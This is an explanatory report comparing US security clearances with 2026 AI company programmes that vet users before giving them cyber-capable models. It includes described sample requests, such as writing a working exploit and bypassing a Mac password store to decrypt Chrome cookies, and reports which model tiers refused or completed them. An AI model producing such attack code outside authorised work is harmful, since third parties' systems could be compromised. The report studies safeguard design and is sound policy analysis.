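# Government security clearances and continuous vetting as a model for vetting users of dangerous AI capabilities

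## What a clearance is, and how AI companies vet users now

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. About four million people hold one in the United States. Each has passed a background investigation and been judged eligible under written guidelines, and automated checks run on their records for as long as they stay cleared. In 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, built similar vetting systems. Their newest models can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them, and the companies give the freest use of these capabilities only to customers whose identity, employer and purpose they have checked. Governments have some seventy years of experience with what such vetting costs and whom it misses. The AI companies are new to it, so the older system is worth examining in detail.

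### What a clearance decides

The American security clearance process dates from the early 1950s and has roots in the Second World War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), no statute defines the term "security clearance"; its meaning comes from executive orders and practice. Only a federal agency can grant a clearance, and only to someone whose government work requires one, whether as a civil servant, a soldier or a contractor's employee. An agency has to sponsor the person for a particular job, so people cannot apply on their own. The President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices don't need a clearance, because the Constitution sets the qualifications for their offices, but congressional and court staff do.

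An executive order defines three levels by the harm a leak would do. Unauthorised disclosure of Confidential information would cause "damage to the national security", of Secret information "serious damage", and of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". The agency that owns a piece of information picks its level, and agencies do not all apply the definitions the same way, so similar jobs in two departments can require different clearances. Trusted Workforce 2.0, the reform of federal vetting that began in 2018, uses one type of investigation for both Confidential and Secret clearances and a more demanding one for Top Secret, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Some of the most sensitive material is also held in compartments with their own access lists.

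A clearance establishes that a person is eligible for access to classified information, but access itself is a separate step. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research institute RAND, lists what a person needs before seeing classified information: a favourable decision on eligibility, an agency's sponsorship for a post that requires access, a need for the specific information, a signed nondisclosure agreement and any security briefing the post requires. Someone who moves to a job without classified work can lose access at once but remain eligible for a set period.

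Many more people are eligible for access to classified information than have it. The most recent detailed public count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible, 1,384,060 of them at Top Secret, and 2,949,756 were "in access". The other 1,294,181, about three in ten, had passed the vetting but had no access to classified information. Many of them support the military in posts where they might need access at short notice, so the government vets them in advance and decides separately what each of them may read.

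Later totals depend on who is counted. GAO put the "national security population" at about 5.4 million in October 2022, but that figure also includes people eligible for sensitive positions, whether or not the job involves secrets. According to Defense One (2025), the director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) said in December 2024 that his agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous vetting. Four million is a reasonable rough estimate of the number of clearance holders.

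DCSA, a Defense Department agency, carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. About two dozen other agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, do some or all of their own. Investigators collect records and interviews and pass them to an adjudicator, who weighs them against thirteen published guidelines and makes the decision. The adjudicator is always a federal employee, generally in the sponsoring agency. The Director of National Intelligence sets the policy that investigators and adjudicators follow. Cleared people used to face a repeat investigation every five to ten years. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the system, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that DCSA stopped offering those at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now enrols people in continuous vetting instead.

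### Why AI companies restrict hacking skills

AI companies can't always tell from a request whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be preparation for patching the code or for attacking someone who runs it. Security people call such requests dual-use, and much of their ordinary work involves them. For example, a defender checking whether a patch works has to try the attack it should stop.

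AI companies train their models to refuse some requests that could be dangerous, and they also run separate automated filters, called classifiers, that block traffic that looks dangerous. Both methods also block honest users. By the summer of 2026, many cyber defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

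Two prompts in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) show how AI companies now limit dangerous capabilities to approved users. In the first, the user names a published flaw in React Server Components, which is widely used web software, and asks for a working exploit with documentation. On an ordinary account, the filter flags the chat, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers a version scanner and detection rules instead. On an approved account, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second prompt asks for a test of the exploit against a live website, by making the site run a harmless command that prints details of its operating system. GPT-5.5 declines this even for the approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of customers, builds the attack and reports that it has compromised a test service.

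Neither prompt's wording shows who is asking or who owns the website. The answer changed because of the account's standing. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had stated the principle that risk depends on the user, and on the signals of trust around that user, as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. A clearance system relies on much the same assumption, that judging a person can replace judging each thing the person does.

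### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on 5 February 2026. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of several models it trained to refuse less. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. On 10 August the company split access into two tiers under the name of its security product line, Daybreak.

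Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser filters, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds the purpose-trained security models, for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits and attacking systems to test them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models in each tier completed a set of advanced requests the company had assembled, on subjects like chaining exploits, bypassing a login and gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the time, completed 1.5% of them on a standard account and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

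The small rise from 1.5% to 2.0% makes sense because Blue removes the filters, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse requests like these. The result doesn't show that Blue is useless, since the test contains only requests that Blue is not meant for, and OpenAI gave no comparable rate for routine defensive work. The score also counts responses whether or not the code in them works. Still, for anyone who wants help with an attack, whether for good or bad purposes, the check that matters is the one for access to Red. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies, which either a penetration tester or a thief could use. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

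At first, approval mainly gave users a model that refused fewer requests. In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 across the board. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but worse in a harder test with a standard limit on the number of turns. By November, OpenAI claimed that its new GPT-6 Cyber outperformed its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra did not refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, in the trade publication CyberScoop). A mistaken approval therefore gives the user more capability than it did in the spring.

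The rules on who may apply have also tightened. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November its help page offered individuals only Blue, with a minimum age of 18. Red was for approved businesses, though some individuals held it as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber required further approval beyond Red. Governments apply through a separate form. Paying for a contract does not guarantee admission.

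OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security, restrictions on approved uses, and legal attestations in which the applicant formally vouches for the work. Since September, individual members have had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small physical device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. Reviewers may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and the defensive tasks it plans. Approved users must agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. After approval, an administrator must switch on the looser settings before they take effect. Monitoring continues after approval.

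In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access. Identity checks fit that description, but the help page also lists the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem as a factor, and that seems hard to assess without a good deal of discretion.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a few organisations that secure critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before comparable models reached the public or criminals. A separate Cyber Verification Program, with a single level of access, loosened the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it would widen this programme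 and add Mythos-class models to it. The new version launched on 6 October with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking reported flaws. It is the only tier open to individuals, such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (who look for flaws in return for rewards). An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to basic account security. All applicants describe their intended work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

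Red Team Access permits exploit development and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for at most 75 users. Here Anthropic asks for evidence of a track record. A testing firm can qualify to apply with one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A small firm without such proof can still apply if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its testing services, two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security, and it can produce a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Applicants must also attest that they have background checks in place, so Anthropic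 relies on employers to vouch for their staff. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has made decisions take longer.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems that many others depend on, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no deadline for the review.

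All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service to knock it offline), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last prohibition catches only users who state their intent, so vetting or monitoring has to stop those who hide it. Approval doesn't change Anthropic's safeguards outside cybersecurity, such as those on biology.

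It is unclear whether Google runs a comparable programme for its own Gemini models. Google's cloud service sells access to Claude, and its customers can apply for any of Anthropic's three tiers.

### Secrets and abilities

All three clearance levels are based on the damage disclosure would cause, which suits a system that protects government-owned information that becomes dangerous when the wrong person reads it. AI vetting controls access to an ability that the user can take away and apply elsewhere. In the React case, the approved user learned no secret, because the flaw was public and the prompt linked to the public notice. But the user got a piece of skilled work done and could use the result against any vulnerable server on the internet.

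When a cleared employee leaks, the government that vetted them suffers the loss, whereas an attack by an approved AI user can harm a third party, such as a hospital, that had no say in the approval. The AI company therefore has to consider whether the user is authorised to access a particular machine, a question that rarely arises in clearance cases. Both companies require that authorisation, but for systems outside their control they rely largely on the customer's word.

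A hacker whom OpenAI turns away can try a different model, whereas a person who fails to get a clearance has no other lawful source of the same secrets. In February, OpenAI expected that many capable models would soon be widely available, including some open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

An AI company can sometimes give users the benefit of a dangerous capability without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic argued in August that the risk is highest when a user steers the model directly, and falls sharply when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. For this reason, its partners' security tools run Mythos in the background. Governments do roughly the same when they release a summary with the sensitive parts removed, but a cleared analyst generally has to read the secret to use it.

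The two sometimes overlap. The design of a nuclear weapon is both a secret and a set of instructions for building one, and governments guard it for both reasons. But most classified material doesn't contain instructions of this kind, and most of what a hacking model produces contains no secrets.

The table lists the vetting steps that Walsh and colleagues describe, alongside the nearest equivalent in each AI programme. The move from eligibility to access has its own row.

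| Stage | US clearance | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Job offer and sponsorship by an agency | Individual applies alone (Blue only), or an organisation applies | Individual applies alone (Defense Access only), or an organisation applies |
| Application | Vetting questionnaire, sometimes fingerprints | Details of the organisation and intended defensive work | Identity or business details and a description of the work |
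| Early decision | Preliminary determination or interim clearance | None published | A lower tier while review for a higher one continues |
| Investigation | Records, other sources and sometimes an interview | Identity and trust verification | Identity check; proof of testing work for Red Team Access |
| Decision | Adjudicator, under thirteen guidelines | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access |
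| Access | Need-to-know, nondisclosure agreement, briefing | Agreement to use rules; administrator switches access on | Agreement to terms; administrator assigns access on most products |
| Afterwards | Continuous vetting of the person's records | Monitoring of use | Monitoring of use, generally with data retention |

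## The background investigation: steps, time and cost

The background investigation accounts for about 94% of what the US government pays to vet someone for a Top Secret clearance. AI companies do very little investigation of this kind on their own applicants. Whether they should do more depends on what each step finds, how long it takes and what it costs.

### One applicant's file

When a defence contractor wants to hire a software engineer for Top Secret work, it makes a conditional offer and an agency sponsors the clearance. The engineer gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on subjects including homes, jobs, foreign travel and close associates. The government has begun to replace this form with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which should eventually fill in known answers automatically. The Performance Accountability Council counted just over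 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026. That quarter, 2.9% of cases were returned for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

eCFR's *Attachment B to Subpart B of Part 147*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, lists the work that follows, under a standard the government has since revised. Investigators check FBI and other agency files, credit reports, and police and court records. They confirm the engineer's birth, citizenship and most important degree. They interview supervisors or coworkers from every job of six months or more in the past seven years, neighbours from the past three years, and anyone the engineer divorced in the past ten. They also interview four references, at least two of whom they must find for themselves. The engineer sits for an interview too, and some intelligence and law enforcement agencies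 add a polygraph.

The sources overlap, but each can reveal something the others miss. Fingerprints can link an old arrest to someone who has since changed names, and local police files may include arrests that were never reported to the FBI. A credit report shows debts. A former manager may know about misconduct that ended in a quiet resignation, while an ex-spouse may know about drinking or money trouble and has less reason than a friend to hide it. In the interview, the investigator can ask the engineer about gaps and contradictions in these records and accounts.

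The investigator combines the results in a "report of investigation". The report goes to an adjudicator who took no part in collecting the information, according to the government fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*.

### Which steps find problems

Direct evidence on which sources reveal applicants' problems is thirty years old. In *SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996), a Defense Department study, experienced adjudicators reviewed Top Secret investigations at four agencies. The 1,028 usable cases all involved first-time applicants aged 28 or over whose files contained some problem, such as debt or heavy drinking. In 60% of cases the applicant had disclosed a problem on the questionnaire, and in another 21% it came out in the interview. Only 19% depended on any other source.

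The table shows how often each of the other sources revealed a problem that the applicant had not disclosed. It also shows the price DCSA (2025) set, effective October 2026, for the same kind of check when bought separately.

| Source | Contacts that revealed an undisclosed problem | Price as a single item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Former spouse | 12.3% | $424 |
| Financial records | 7.2% | $12 (credit check) |
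| Supervisor or coworker | 5.6% | $424 |
| Reference found by the investigator | 4.2% | $424 |
| Employment records | 3.8% | $275 |
| Local police and court records | 3.3% | $275 |
| Reference named by the applicant | 3.2% | $424 |
| Neighbour | 2.3% | $424 |
| FBI name check | 1.2% | $24 |
| FBI fingerprint check | 0.7% | $10 |

Dividing price by yield gives a crude cost per hidden problem found of about $170 for credit checks, $3,400 for former spouses and $18,000 for neighbours. These figures combine old yields with new prices. They also apply only to people with a known problem, so the costs across all applicants would be much higher. But the ranking, which puts cheap records checks ahead of most interviews, is probably sound.

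The study began with files in which investigators had found a problem, so it can't show how many problems they missed. It also can't show what would happen if the government dropped the weaker checks, since some applicants may have admitted to an arrest only because they expected the FBI's files to reveal it. More than 2,100 checks of birth, residence and education records exposed no undisclosed problems. But such records also help to catch people using an invented identity, which the study did not examine and which may be the more common kind of fraud for an AI company.

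Reviewers looked more closely at 177 cases in which a source other than the applicant had revealed the problem. Of these, 45 ended in a denial or a resignation over security issues. The polygraph was the significant source in 20 of the 45. It therefore contributed a good deal at the agencies that used it, although its accuracy is disputed.

Most of the problems were not ones an AI company would look for. Money was the first problem recorded in 28% of cases, foreign influence in 15%, and misuse of computers in four cases out of 1,028. That last number would surely be higher today, but the investigation was designed to find people who might betray secrets. A skilled criminal hacker with no debts and a tidy private life could look fine in most of these sources.

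### Starting work early

An agency can let a recruit start work before the full investigation is finished by making a preliminary determination, based on clean forms, fingerprints and a set of automated "high-yield" record checks. DCSA doesn't charge for these checks. About 80% of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. For high-risk positions, which include Top Secret work, a preliminary determination took 24 days on average in the spring of 2026.

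An interim clearance gives temporary access to classified information. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists the May 2020 directive on these clearances. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), an estimated 45% of contractors reported faster decisions on interim clearances under the current reforms. An estimated 52% had trouble getting information about ongoing investigations.

OpenAI and Anthropic's vetting is closer to this early stage than to a full investigation. They check identity and a few records, then grant access. The government keeps investigating afterwards and can reverse its decision once it has the interview results, but neither company has described a slower second round of checks on people it has already approved.

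### How long it takes

Officials quote two measures of processing time. End-to-end time runs from the day an agency starts collecting information from the applicant until the adjudicator's decision is recorded. Investigation time covers only the investigators' part.

In *Personnel Vetting*, GAO director Czyz (2026) told Congress that the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases took 206 days end to end in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The average for high-risk cases rose to 220 days that summer, then fell to 148 in the first quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council projected 146 days for the second quarter, and its target is now 75.

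Investigations have sped up more. For the fastest 90% of DCSA's high-risk cases, the average investigation time fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. (The council's supplement gives 60 for what appears to be the same measure.) The figures for investigation time and total waiting time do not cover exactly the same cases, but they suggest that more than half of the wait now comes from paperwork, queues and adjudication.

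The "fastest 90%" convention, which Congress established in 2004, leaves out the slowest cases. In 2026 the council began to report all cases, which raised the spring average for high-risk investigations from 67 days to 82. If both averages are right, the slowest tenth must have averaged around 217 days, or seven months, for the investigation alone. Investigators have more to resolve when an applicant has lived abroad or has a complicated history, so the slowest cases may well include many people with international careers.

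The improvement may not last. DCSA's pending cases grew from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, and the council expects investigations to slow as a result. Delays also affect people who do similar work to trusted access users. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that the US cyber defence agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September.

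DCSA hopes that AI will shorten the checks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that an official in June described using it "to make these little tiny decisions" and then passing them up to a human. The headline must refer to particular steps or easy cases, since a whole Top Secret investigation still took 82 days on average that quarter. A separate service, eVetting, uses fixed rules to approve simple cases at lower levels without a human adjudicator. For moderate-risk jobs without access to secrets, the Performance Accountability Council credits eVetting with getting people to work more than 20 days sooner.

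### What it costs

The table shows the standard prices, by tier, that DCSA charges other agencies from October 2026. "Public trust" jobs are those in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but would not harm national security.

| Tier | Typical positions | Investigation | With Defense Department adjudication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low risk | $197 | $338 |
| 2 | Moderate-risk public trust | $455 | $735 |
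| 3 | Confidential and Secret | $455 | $735 |
| 4 | High-risk public trust | $4,460 | $4,810 |
| 5 | Top Secret | $5,890 | $6,240 |

Tier 5 costs thirteen times as much as Tier 3, and interviews account for much of the difference. A Tier 3 investigation for a Secret clearance normally relies on records, and DCSA charges another $1,056 if something in the file requires an interview with the applicant. At DCSA's item prices, interviews with four references and one full interview with the applicant would cost $2,835, while a credit check, a fingerprint check and a search of FBI files together cost $46. The government is reducing the five tiers to three, and the first agencies to switch pay $197, $845 and $6,000 for the new tiers.

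DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists the price of a Top Secret investigation as $5,596 in fiscal 2018, $4,435 in 2024 and $5,890 since 2026. DCSA aims to recover its full costs from these charges.

Computer systems are a further expense. DCSA conducts about 2 million investigations a year, most of them much simpler than a Top Secret case, and still runs them on old software. The Defense Department began work on a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019. Through fiscal 2024 it spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and on maintaining the old systems, and Czyz reported a projection of another $2.2 billion through 2031. Spread over 2 million investigations a year from 2017 to 2031, the total is about $150 per investigation. The department now plans to complete development in 2027, but GAO still considers the schedule unreliable.

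The government created NBIS because hackers stole sensitive information on more than 22 million people in two breaches in 2015 at the Office of Personnel Management, which then held the vetting files. Similar files on the world's penetration testers would also be a very attractive target, and an AI company that collected them would have to pay to protect them.

### Ten thousand applicants

Only agencies can order a Top Secret investigation from DCSA. If an AI company could order them at the same prices, investigating 10,000 trusted access applicants would cost $58.9 million, or $62.4 million with adjudication. Secret-level investigations would cost $4.55 million before any extra interviews. If matching a photo ID to a selfie cost $18, which is what DCSA charges for a stand-alone fingerprint check, identity checks for all 10,000 would cost $180,000.

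A large AI company and some of its customers could afford the $58.9 million. A testing firm that filled all 75 places allowed under Anthropic's Red Team Access would owe about $442,000. A volunteer who maintains open-source software would usually need someone else to pay the $5,890.

The delay is harder to accept. An applicant who began when OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and waited 146 days would have had an answer in about October, after the company had released the model's successor. The fastest 9,000 applicants would together wait about 3,600 person-years, whereas all 10,000 would wait about 55 person-years if Anthropic met its two-day target for Defense Access. Admitting people after a preliminary determination would cut the average wait to around 24 days, but the company would be relying on quick record checks for the next few months anyway. The 10,000 cases would also affect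 everyone else in the queue, since they would add about 7% to DCSA's yearly load of 142,000 initial high-tier investigations.

### What an AI company could copy

The questionnaire and the interview are the easiest steps to copy, and in the 1996 study they revealed most of the problems. They would probably work less well for an AI company, because a user who lies to one mainly risks losing an account, while lying on a government form risks the clearance and the job that depends on it, as Walsh and colleagues warn applicants. Criminals who want a hacking tool have good reason to risk an account.

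An interview could still catch some of them, because the interviewer could test whether the applicant does the work described. A penetration tester should be able to discuss a recent job in detail, including how the client gave permission. A half-hour video call with a security engineer would cost far less than DCSA's $1,139 interview and would be harder to fake than a written description. The company could also phone an employer or former client, using contact details it found itself. The 1996 figures give some support for this, since references whom investigators found revealed slightly more than those the applicant named.

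Not everyone needs every check. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, developed and tested a two-phase version of the old reinvestigation, in which investigators approached references and neighbours only if other sources had raised a concern. An AI company could likewise check identity and business records and search the public web for every applicant, then interview only those who look odd or who want the strongest tools.

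Other steps depend on the state. A private company can't search the FBI's investigative files at will, and the law limits its use of credit and criminal records. Interviews with neighbours and ex-spouses require staff in the field, and people who would talk to a federal investigator might refuse a software company. Few applicants would agree to such questions to get a subscription.

Government checks would make most sense for the small groups with the most dangerous access. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier is the obvious candidate, because the US government already takes part in its reviews. At Tier 5 prices, investigating a full team of 25 would cost $147,250, a modest sum for an organisation that tests power grids or bank transfers. The months-long wait would still be a problem unless team members already held clearances.

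## The thirteen guidelines for judging a person, and which bear on AI misuse

The adjudicator who receives an investigator's report judges it under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence signed the directive in December 2016. It took effect in June 2017, and adjudicators still use that text. According to the Department of Energy, it replaced guidelines first issued in 1997. ClearanceJobs (2017) reports that officials had spent eight years studying the previous version and discussing changes with other agencies. An AI company writing standards for its own applicants could start from SEAD 4, but only four of the thirteen guidelines deal mainly with conduct that should worry such a company.

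### How the guidelines work

ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the text of the directive, letters the guidelines A to M. Each guideline opens with a "concern" that explains why a kind of conduct matters. It then lists disqualifying conditions, which can count against an applicant, and mitigating conditions, which can outweigh them.

Guideline M, on the use of information technology, is the closest to AI misuse. The concern is that people who break the rules on computers may not protect sensitive systems. Disqualifying conditions include entering a system without authorisation, locking others out of one, and using one system to break into another. An applicant can mitigate these by showing that the conduct happened long ago, or in such unusual circumstances that it is unlikely to recur. It also helps if the misuse was minor and meant only to get the organisation's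 work done, if it was an accident the applicant promptly reported and tried to fix, or if it came from poor training.

Adjudicators apply the "whole-person concept", weighing all the reliable information they have about someone, good and bad, rather than adding up points. They consider how serious the conduct was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether the person acted voluntarily, and why. They also consider whether the person has reformed, could be blackmailed or pressured, and is likely to do it again. Either one serious matter or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a denial. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", which in practice means against the applicant.

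Very few facts disqualify a person automatically. The main one is current illegal drug use or addiction. A 2008 law called the Bond Amendment bars agencies from clearing such a person, and no official can waive the ban. In other cases adjudicators can approve someone with a warning, or with conditions such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. An AI company can similarly offer a less capable tier to an applicant it has doubts about.

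### How judges treat past hacking

When the Defense Department proposes to deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance, the employee can contest this before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, whose administrative judges publish their reasons. These cases are harder than average because adjudicators approve the easy ones without a hearing, but they show what happens to applicants who have broken into computers.

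ClearanceJobs' *Potentially Affected Persons* (2010) reports that most Guideline M cases involved unauthorised use of a computer system, almost always an employee viewing pornography at work. Judges therefore have less experience with hackers than the guideline's title suggests.

One of the most serious break-ins ended in a clearance. In 1997, an engineer at a space contractor had permission to look for weaknesses in one of his employer's systems. He went much further and hacked into five companies he had worked for, then tried to attack his employer's system from theirs. He pleaded guilty to felony computer fraud, and two later employers fired him when they learned of the charge. The administrative judge, Malone (2005), in *ISCR Case No. 03-09001*, cleared him seven years after the break-ins. (ISCR stands for Industrial Security Clearance Review.)

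In *ISCR Case No. 08-10804*, Rivera (2011) cleared a network security specialist who had often broken into private wireless networks between 2005 and 2008, mostly as a student. The specialist said that he went no further after finding a way in, and that he emailed the owners about the weakness. The government knew about the break-ins only because he had disclosed them.

Two applicants who had done less damage lost their cases. In *ISCR Case No. 05-13515*, Braeman (2007) denied a clearance to an engineer who had altered satellite television cards at college to get free channels for himself, relatives and four friends. The engineer had also copied more than 200 programs without paying and hidden earlier marijuana use on his clearance form. The government withdrew its Guideline M allegation, and Braeman ruled for him on drugs and criminal conduct but against him under Guideline E, personal conduct.

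Borgstrom (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-02486*, denied a systems administrator a clearance under Guideline M alone. On about six occasions, he had changed the passwords of coworkers he felt had insulted him, so that they had to ask him to let them back in. He answered "no" to the form's question about such conduct but admitted it in his interview.

Candour, motive and the time since the last offence explain these results better than the harm done, because the felon who hacked five companies got a clearance and the man who inconvenienced his coworkers did not. References also mattered, particularly from people who knew what the applicant had done. Former colleagues at two of the hacked companies vouched for Malone's applicant despite what he had done to their systems. Borgstrom's applicant had glowing letters from two current colleagues, but neither seemed to know about the passwords. An AI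 company that takes references for someone with a past incident should ask whether the referee knows about it.

Legitimate security work can also look suspicious in an applicant's record. ClearanceJobsBlog's *Security Clearance Denial* describes an applicant who had visited websites with tutorials on cracking passwords and attacking networks, which he called "ethical hacking". The judge denied him a clearance because the browsing had broken his employer's rules and he had tried to hide it. Many honest applicants for trusted access read the same kind of material, so a company would learn more by asking whether the employer had approved the work than by looking at the reading alone.

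In *ISCR Case No. 24-01209*, Driskill (2026) accepted an applicant's defence under Guideline M, which covers computer misuse, but denied the clearance over sexual behaviour, psychological conditions and personal conduct. An AI company that copied all thirteen guidelines could likewise reject someone over private matters even after resolving the computer misuse concern in their favour.

### Why people fail

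The best available count of denials by guideline comes from a letter that the head of the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, sent to Congress in October 2017. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports the letter's figures, which cover 486 contractor employees whom the Defense Department denied clearances that year. Finances figured in 378 of the denials, or 78%, and personal conduct in 102, with some denials citing several guidelines. All 486 people had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016, so the proportions may differ for other applicants. But Hakamaa, a former background investigator, found a similar pattern in the 627 cases that the hearings office published in 2025, where financial issues outnumbered all others combined.

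The letter doesn't list Guideline M or Guideline K (handling protected information) among the grounds for denial. Each accounted for six of the 114 suspensions that the agency reported for fiscal 2017, while criminal conduct accounted for 39. Clearance decisions have involved debt far more often than hacking, so AI companies can borrow the system's wording on computer misuse but have only a limited record of its use to learn from.

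The letter also shows how much early checks can miss. The government gave 165 of the 486 people interim clearances before denying them final ones. Investigators later found that 151 of those 165 had existing problems they had not disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic stop vetting at roughly this stage, so they could miss similar applicants.

People almost never lose or are denied a clearance for a psychological condition alone. DCSA's *Mental Health and your Security Clearance Eligibility* (2022) reports on 5.4 million adjudicative actions between 2012 and 2020. About 97,000 involved psychological issues, and adjudicators denied or revoked eligibility for psychological concerns in 62 of those. The Department of Defense later described an analysis of more than 7.7 million cases from 2013 to 2023. DCSA (2024) found that 1,165 people in that period lost or failed to gain eligibility over psychological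 concerns combined with other problems. No one lost or was denied eligibility solely for seeking care, and avoiding clearly needed treatment was often a factor.

These figures leave out people who avoid seeing a doctor because they fear losing their clearance, and DCSA acknowledges that many do. An AI company that asked users about their mental health would probably create the same fear and catch almost nobody.

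### Sorting the guidelines

The table ranks the guidelines by how well they would help an AI company spot misuse of hacking tools. The third column shows how many of the 486 denials in 2017 cited each guideline.

| Guideline | Examples of disqualifying conduct | Denials | Use for AI vetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M: Use of information technology | Breaking into a system, locking others out | Not listed | Strong |
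| K: Handling protected information | Leaking secrets or a company's confidential data | Not listed | Strong |
| E: Personal conduct | Lying to the vetter, breaking written commitments | 102 | Strong on honesty, weak on private life |
| J: Criminal conduct | Crimes, including uncharged ones | 63 | Strong for computer crime, fraud and extortion |
| F: Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth | 378 | Arguable |
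| B: Foreign influence | Relatives or property abroad that create leverage | 33 | Arguable |
| L: Outside activities | A second job that conflicts with security duties | Not listed | Arguable |
| A: Allegiance to the United States | Supporting sabotage, terrorism or espionage | Not listed | Weak, except for support of violence or sabotage |
| C: Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | 23 | Weak |
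| D: Sexual behaviour | Sexual crimes, conduct that invites blackmail | 3 | Improper, except for crimes |
| G: Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving, drinking on the job | 21 | Improper |
| H: Drug involvement | Illegal use, misuse of prescriptions | 66 | Improper |
| I: Psychological conditions | Behaviour or a diagnosis that casts doubt on judgement | 2 | Improper |

Guideline M needs little change to apply to AI misuse. An AI company could ask whether an applicant has entered, altered or blocked a system without permission in recent years, and add a question about bans from other AI providers. Guideline K already covers confidential business information as well as government secrets. The closest cases for an AI company would be a tester who published a flaw in a client's system before it was fixed, or a user who lent a friend their login for trusted access.

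Guideline E is useful mainly for its rules on honesty. Refusing to answer lawful questions truthfully normally ends a clearance application, and an AI company could adopt that rule almost word for word. But Guideline E also covers "inappropriate behavior" and any private conduct that could harm someone's reputation if it became known, and a company has no good reason to collect this information about its users. A company would also need to narrow Guideline J, which covers all crime and doesn't require a conviction. A recent fraud or extortion case is relevant to whether someone will misuse an exploit generator, but an old shoplifting offence has little bearing on it.

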